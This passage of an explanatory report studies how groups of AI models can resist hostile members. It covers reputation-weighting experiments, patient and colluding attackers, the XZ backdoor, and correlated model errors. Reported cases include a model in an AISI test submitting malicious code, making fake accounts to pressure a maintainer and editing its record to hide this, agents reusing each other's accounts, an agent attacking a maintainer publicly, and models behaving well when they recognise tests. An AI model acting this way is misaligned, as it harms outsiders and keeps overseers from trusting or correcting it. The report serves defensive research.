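| Hostile agents | Debate without reputation | Their system without reputation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| 1 of 5 | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| 2 of 5 | 62% | 69% | 84% |
| 3 of 5 | 31% | 33% | 83% |
| 5 of 10 | 48% | 54% | 86% |

With three lying models, the full system answered 127 questions correctly and the version without reputation answered 51, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The other baselines included fixed chains, automatically designed workflows and a system with a central controller. When the researchers made the controller hostile, accuracy fell from 84% to 14%, so the safety of a system with a single trusted coordinator depends on the model in that role.

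Zhang and colleagues ran the widest set of attacks. They combined seven attacks with four ways of choosing the ten members and four ways of choosing the three hostile ones, for 112 conditions on each set of 100 tasks. The baselines included majority voting and *Beta reputation*, which weights each member by its average past score. These are average scores on competition mathematics and on programming:

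| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59% | 44% | 80% | 52% |
| Beta reputation | 55% | 54% | 77% | 74% |
| MiniRep | 67% | 62% | 78% | 78% |

Even the simple average removes most of the damage from attacks. In mathematics, attacks lower the score of majority voting by 15.5 points and that of Beta reputation by 0.9. When every member is honest, the defense lowers the score by about four points.

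MiniRep had the highest score in mathematics, but its lead over Beta reputation was larger without an attack (11.5 points) than under one (7.6 points), so resistance to attacks doesn't explain the lead. When the group consisted only of the weaker models, both methods scored about 36% under attack. In programming, MiniRep's average under attack was almost the same as that of EigenTrust, a reputation system designed for file-sharing networks. On a test of labelling emotions, Beta reputation did slightly better than MiniRep by one of two measures.

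None of the seven baselines was Hedge, so the experiment doesn't show how a rule with a guarantee would have compared. With ten members and true scores, a tuned Hedge would make at most about 11 more expected mistakes over 100 tasks than the best member. That bound is larger than most of the gaps between the reputation systems in the table, so 100 tasks are too few to tell from the guarantee which rule is better.

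### Whether the record or the checker does the work

In each of the three systems that combine answers, another model supplies the feedback, and the results depend heavily on how good that model is. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the Qwen group's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54% when they replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a group of five.

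GPT-4o mini also had trouble judging programs, often rewarding code that didn't work even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. On a sample of 50 programming problems, the group with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single Llama model that had not communicated with the others solved 32%. These errors were accidental, but a hostile member that learned to persuade the judge could gain weight from its bad answers, as in the earlier example of the misled grader.

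In mathematics, MiniRep's checking model gave low marks to 98% of the tampered answers. It also gave low marks to about 45% of the untampered answers, though some of those it marked down were wrong. The combined detector, meant to identify attacks, flagged only about 35% of the tampered answers in mathematics and about 10% in programming. So MiniRep seems to work mainly by recognising bad answers, whether or not they were tampered with.

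The baselines received the checking model's verdict only after the group had answered, whereas MiniRep used it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that checks current answers but keeps no history, so these results don't show how much the history adds. Li and colleagues' experiment has the same gap, because its version without reputation had no checking models either.

A firm with a reliable checker might not need the group. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might work better. The case for a group is strongest when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, and then the firm could also score its models accurately enough to use Hedge.

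### Attackers that wait, collude or adapt

Only Zhang and colleagues set out to test hostile members that behave well at first. In their "on-off" attack, the three hostile members answered honestly on the first 30 tasks, then attacked on all of the remaining 70. In one programming test where the hostile members included strong models, majority voting fell from 83% to 45% and Beta reputation fell from 79% to 75%, while MiniRep rose from 79% to 81%.

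These figures suggest that an attacker gains little from a short spell of good behaviour, but the attack tested was inefficient. An attacker that lies on every task after the thirtieth gives the scoring rule 70 chances to detect it. The saver described earlier builds up trust and then lies only on the few decisions that matter most. A single successful lie on task 31 would lower these scores by at most one point, even if that task were the only one the operator cared about.

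In some conditions, the attackers also colluded by all giving the same wrong answer, searching for the most damaging wrong answer, or supporting one wrong conclusion with differently worded arguments. Any defence that looks for near-identical text fails against the last of these attacks. In a mathematics test with that attack, MiniRep scored 73% and the best baseline scored 55%.

The "adaptive" attack was surprisingly mild. MiniRep's current state determined which hostile members lied on each task. Because only some of them lied at any one time, majority voting scored 78% to 81% in the programming tests, compared with 45% to 48% under the on-off attack. MiniRep's good results against the adaptive attack are therefore weak evidence that the system resists a clever opponent. The detector could also flag at most three of the ten members at once, which was the number of attackers. Zhang and colleagues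 say they have not tested attacks designed to fool the checking models, or debates in which members revise their answers after reading one another's.

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents attacked the feedback itself. Marketing agents competed for simulated users' votes in one simulation, chatbots competed for customers in another, and fishing companies shared a lake in a third. Each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and at first any report immediately removed the reported agent. The researchers had fine-tuned half of the agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

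In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. A few bad agents also tried to recruit others to file reports or to threaten competitors. The best of the more robust mechanisms removed half as many good agents while removing the same share of bad ones. No mechanism was best in every setting.

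### What instructed deception can show

In most of these experiments, researchers told the hostile members to lie. This hardly matters for showing that a group is vulnerable, because the aggregator in a layered group receives only text, and the same text would mislead it equally if it came from a model with aims of its own. The fall from 92.8% to 44.3% is therefore a fair estimate of how much one lying member can harm that group, though a more capable one might do more harm.

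Evidence that a defence works carries over much less well, because models instructed to lie can be bad at it. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that honest members sometimes persuaded hostile ones to change to the right answer, which may be one reason majority voting did well against a hostile majority. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar effect when lying models in the second layer read honest answers. A model whose own goal was to make the group fail might be harder to persuade. In two of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues changed one operation or number in an honest answer, so no model had to lie.

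Ye and Steinhardt compared hostile agents that were only told to win at any cost with hostile agents that were fine-tuned. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the instructed agents filed somewhat more false reports than good agents did, but they approached the fine-tuned agents' rate only when the instructions hinted at abusing the reports. In the fishing simulation, the same aggressive instructions produced far more false reports than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned agents in that simulation reported mostly real offenders, probably because other companies' overfishing reduced their own catch. A test that used only instructed agents would have underestimated false reporting in two simulations and overestimated it in the third.

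The fine-tuned agents are still an imperfect substitute for a model with long-term aims. Their goals, such as winning votes, came from the simulation, and they had only 15 rounds to pursue them. A patient model might cooperate almost all the time. If it attacked on one task in 1,000, chosen at random, a test with 100 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of including an attack. If it attacked only when the stakes were high, a school mathematics benchmark would probably never trigger an attack.

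## What deployed systems of trust show

A patient attacker, the kind most experiments leave out, has already appeared in ordinary software development. XZ Utils is a free compression library, included in many Linux systems, that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. Anyone could send Collin a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, and he decided which ones to accept, so he acted as the aggregator and the contributors as his advisors.

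One contributor, who used the name Jia Tan, was an attacker. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the case from emails and code records:

| Date | What happened | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a harmless first patch, and more follow | Starts a record |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts one for the first time | Gains a little |
| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer | Others demand more for Jia Tan |
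| By December 2022 | Jia Tan can change the code directly | Gains the power to act alone |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release and starts receiving the bug reports from an automated testing service | Gains some control over scoring |
| June 2023 | "Hans Jansen" supplies a change that the backdoor will later use | No visible change |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides a backdoor among test files and publishes it in version 5.6.0 | Spends it |
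| 28–29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, finds the backdoor and announces it | Loses everything |

The backdoor let the attacker run any command on an affected machine through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Jia Tan spent 847 days building trust, and the backdoor then went undetected for 34 days. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems. Freund found it while looking into unusually slow logins.

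Jia Tan behaved much like the saver described earlier, which builds up weight and lies only when lying gains it the most. For more than two years there were no losses to count, so anyone using a rule based on past losses would have kept trusting this contributor.

The other accounts, Kumar and Ens, fit the models less well. In the theory of fake identities, the fakes give advice and hold weight of their own, but Kumar and Ens contributed no code. They put pressure on Collin, who set the weights, at a time when he had told the mailing list about long-term mental health problems and a lack of time. The worst-case proofs fix the updating rule in advance, so they don't cover an attacker who persuades the aggregator to change it.

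Jia Tan's weight also rose in a jump. At first Collin reviewed every patch, but by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code without asking. The influence limiter would have capped the harm a contributor could do at the value of their past help, and a backdoor in SSH does far more harm than two years of small fixes could offset. But a code project controls influence by granting access, and the access needed to correct a typo is also enough to insert a backdoor.

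Requiring two maintainers to approve every change would have made the attack harder, but might not have stopped it. Collin reworked Jansen's change before Jia Tan merged it, and apparently saw nothing wrong. The backdoor itself was in binary files, which reviewers can't read the way they read code.

### Sellers who leave, and voters who score themselves

Online marketplaces have far more participants, so researchers can look for the same pattern statistically. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) tracked sellers on eBay, where buyers rate each transaction. A seller's weekly sales were growing by about 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by about 8% after it, so buyers did give less weight to sellers who disappointed them. Sellers also received more negative ratings just before leaving the site than their lifetime average.

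Ratings show that sellers' reputations fall shortly before they leave. The analysis of optimal attacks predicts this, because a seller who has decided to leave is in the same position as a hostile advisor on its last day. However, a seller whose business is failing might also send goods late or not at all, then close the account, so the ratings don't show how many of these sellers planned to cheat.

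On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, a disputed outcome can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, with votes weighted by the number of tokens held. In March 2025, such a vote settled a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The result was yes, although the two governments had not signed a deal. The cryptocurrency news site The Block reported allegations that one holder had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it refused to refund the losers.

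A quarter of the vote is short of a majority, but UMA's rules fine holders who vote against the winning side, so smaller holders have a reason to vote the way they expect a large one to. The bigger problem is that the vote itself determines holders' scores. In the customs example, the shipment settles which models were wrong, but UMA's system has no such outside check, so holders who push through a false outcome keep their weight and may even gain some. The regret bounds don't protect such a system because they require a score that the advisors don't control.

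### A model that put pressure on a maintainer

In July 2026, a language model attempted something similar to the XZ attack in a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended scope.

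AISI (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

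Mythos 5 was trying to finish its assigned task rather than do harm, so it was not strictly a hostile advisor. That made little difference to the maintainer, who still had to deal with bad code and false supporters.

The incident also included a form of collusion that nobody had arranged. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An operator who treats several copies of a model as separate advisors can't assume they will stay separate if they can leave messages where the others will look.

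At least one related case has occurred outside testing. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to force them to change their mind.

### Good behaviour in tests

An operator may want to use tests to set a model's starting weight. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to be careful about this.

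A model's answers can differ from its actions. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation and made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it simply continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. A good record of answering safety questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act during a long task.

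The second reason is that models may recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
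| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better alignment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, also reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. A model that can tell tests from real work can earn weight during the tests without revealing how it will behave afterwards, and it doesn't need to spend as long building trust as Jia Tan did.

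Even a score of zero can be misleading. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

### Attacks that leave no record

These cases don't show how often people or models attempt such attacks, or how often weighting has stopped them. An attacker like Jia Tan whom a maintainer never promoted would look like any other volunteer who lost interest. We know about the XZ backdoor because Freund found it, and a similar one that nobody found would not appear in any list of cases. AISI's rate of 10 runs out of 122 applies only to a hard hacking task with internet access on and filters off.

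Anthropic has made a rare attempt to count how often serious incidents occur. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other sources, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The search was limited because an automated first stage passed on only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out some tests with internet access. The count concerns break-ins, so it doesn't measure how often a weighting rule would have prevented harm.

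### How often honest models fail together

Researchers can much more easily measure how often honest models make the same mistake, because they can ask many models the same questions. This matters for any panel that votes, because honest models can outvote a mistake only if enough of them don't make it too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

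*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much correlated errors weaken a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if the models had erred independently.

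If c is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models carries about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With nine models and a correlation of c = 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/c, or about 2.6. The models' accuracy was low on this test because people often disagree about its sentences, but the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, where its accuracy was 93%.

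Correlated errors also affect rules that act only when the models agree. The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, their unanimous answers would almost never be wrong.

Enlarging a panel of models doesn't eliminate wrong majorities when the models' errors are correlated. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used 174,384 votes from 28 models to estimate how strongly errors are correlated, and derived the error rate of a majority vote in an infinitely large panel. Suppose every model is right 80% of the time. Nine independent models would produce a wrong majority about 2% of the time, and an infinite number never would. With a correlation of 0.6, about the average they measured between openly available models from different families,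 even an infinite panel is wrong about 14% of the time. (They measure correlation differently from Kohli, so the two figures aren't comparable.) Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps even less, because its errors were almost perfectly correlated across attempts.

The usual advice is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and c is again the correlation between their errors, then

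chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues, using one method, measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, and at that level both would accept 9.8%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the shared rate only to 8.2%. Choosing models that each accept 15% of false claims would reduce it to 6.8%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, mixing families lowered the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% by the same method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

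Mixing the strongest models may not make their errors less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they judged pairs of answers, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an openly available one was 0.07. A firm can therefore get more independent errors by adding weaker models, but this reduces accuracy.

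Regret bounds still hold when advisors share errors, because they don't require advisors to err independently. Shared errors do lower the standard against which regret is measured. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. With enough scored questions, Hedge would come close to 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a firm could reach that level only by knowing which model to follow on each question.

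A method that selects one of the models' answers also cannot succeed when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail. Still, a firm that measures only how often pairs of models err together may underestimate how often all of its models do.

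Shared errors matter most when every member is honest. Suppose nine models vote on yes-or-no questions, each honest model is wrong 10% of the time, and every hostile model always votes for the wrong answer:

| Hostile models among the nine | Wrong majority if honest models err independently | Wrong majority if honest models always err together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
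| 2 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 10% |

Real panels fall somewhere between the last two columns. With no hostile members, the vote is about a hundred times as reliable when errors are independent as when they are shared. That advantage disappears with three hostile members. With four, independent errors make the vote less reliable than shared ones, because the hostile models need only one honest model to be wrong, and that is more likely when errors are independent.
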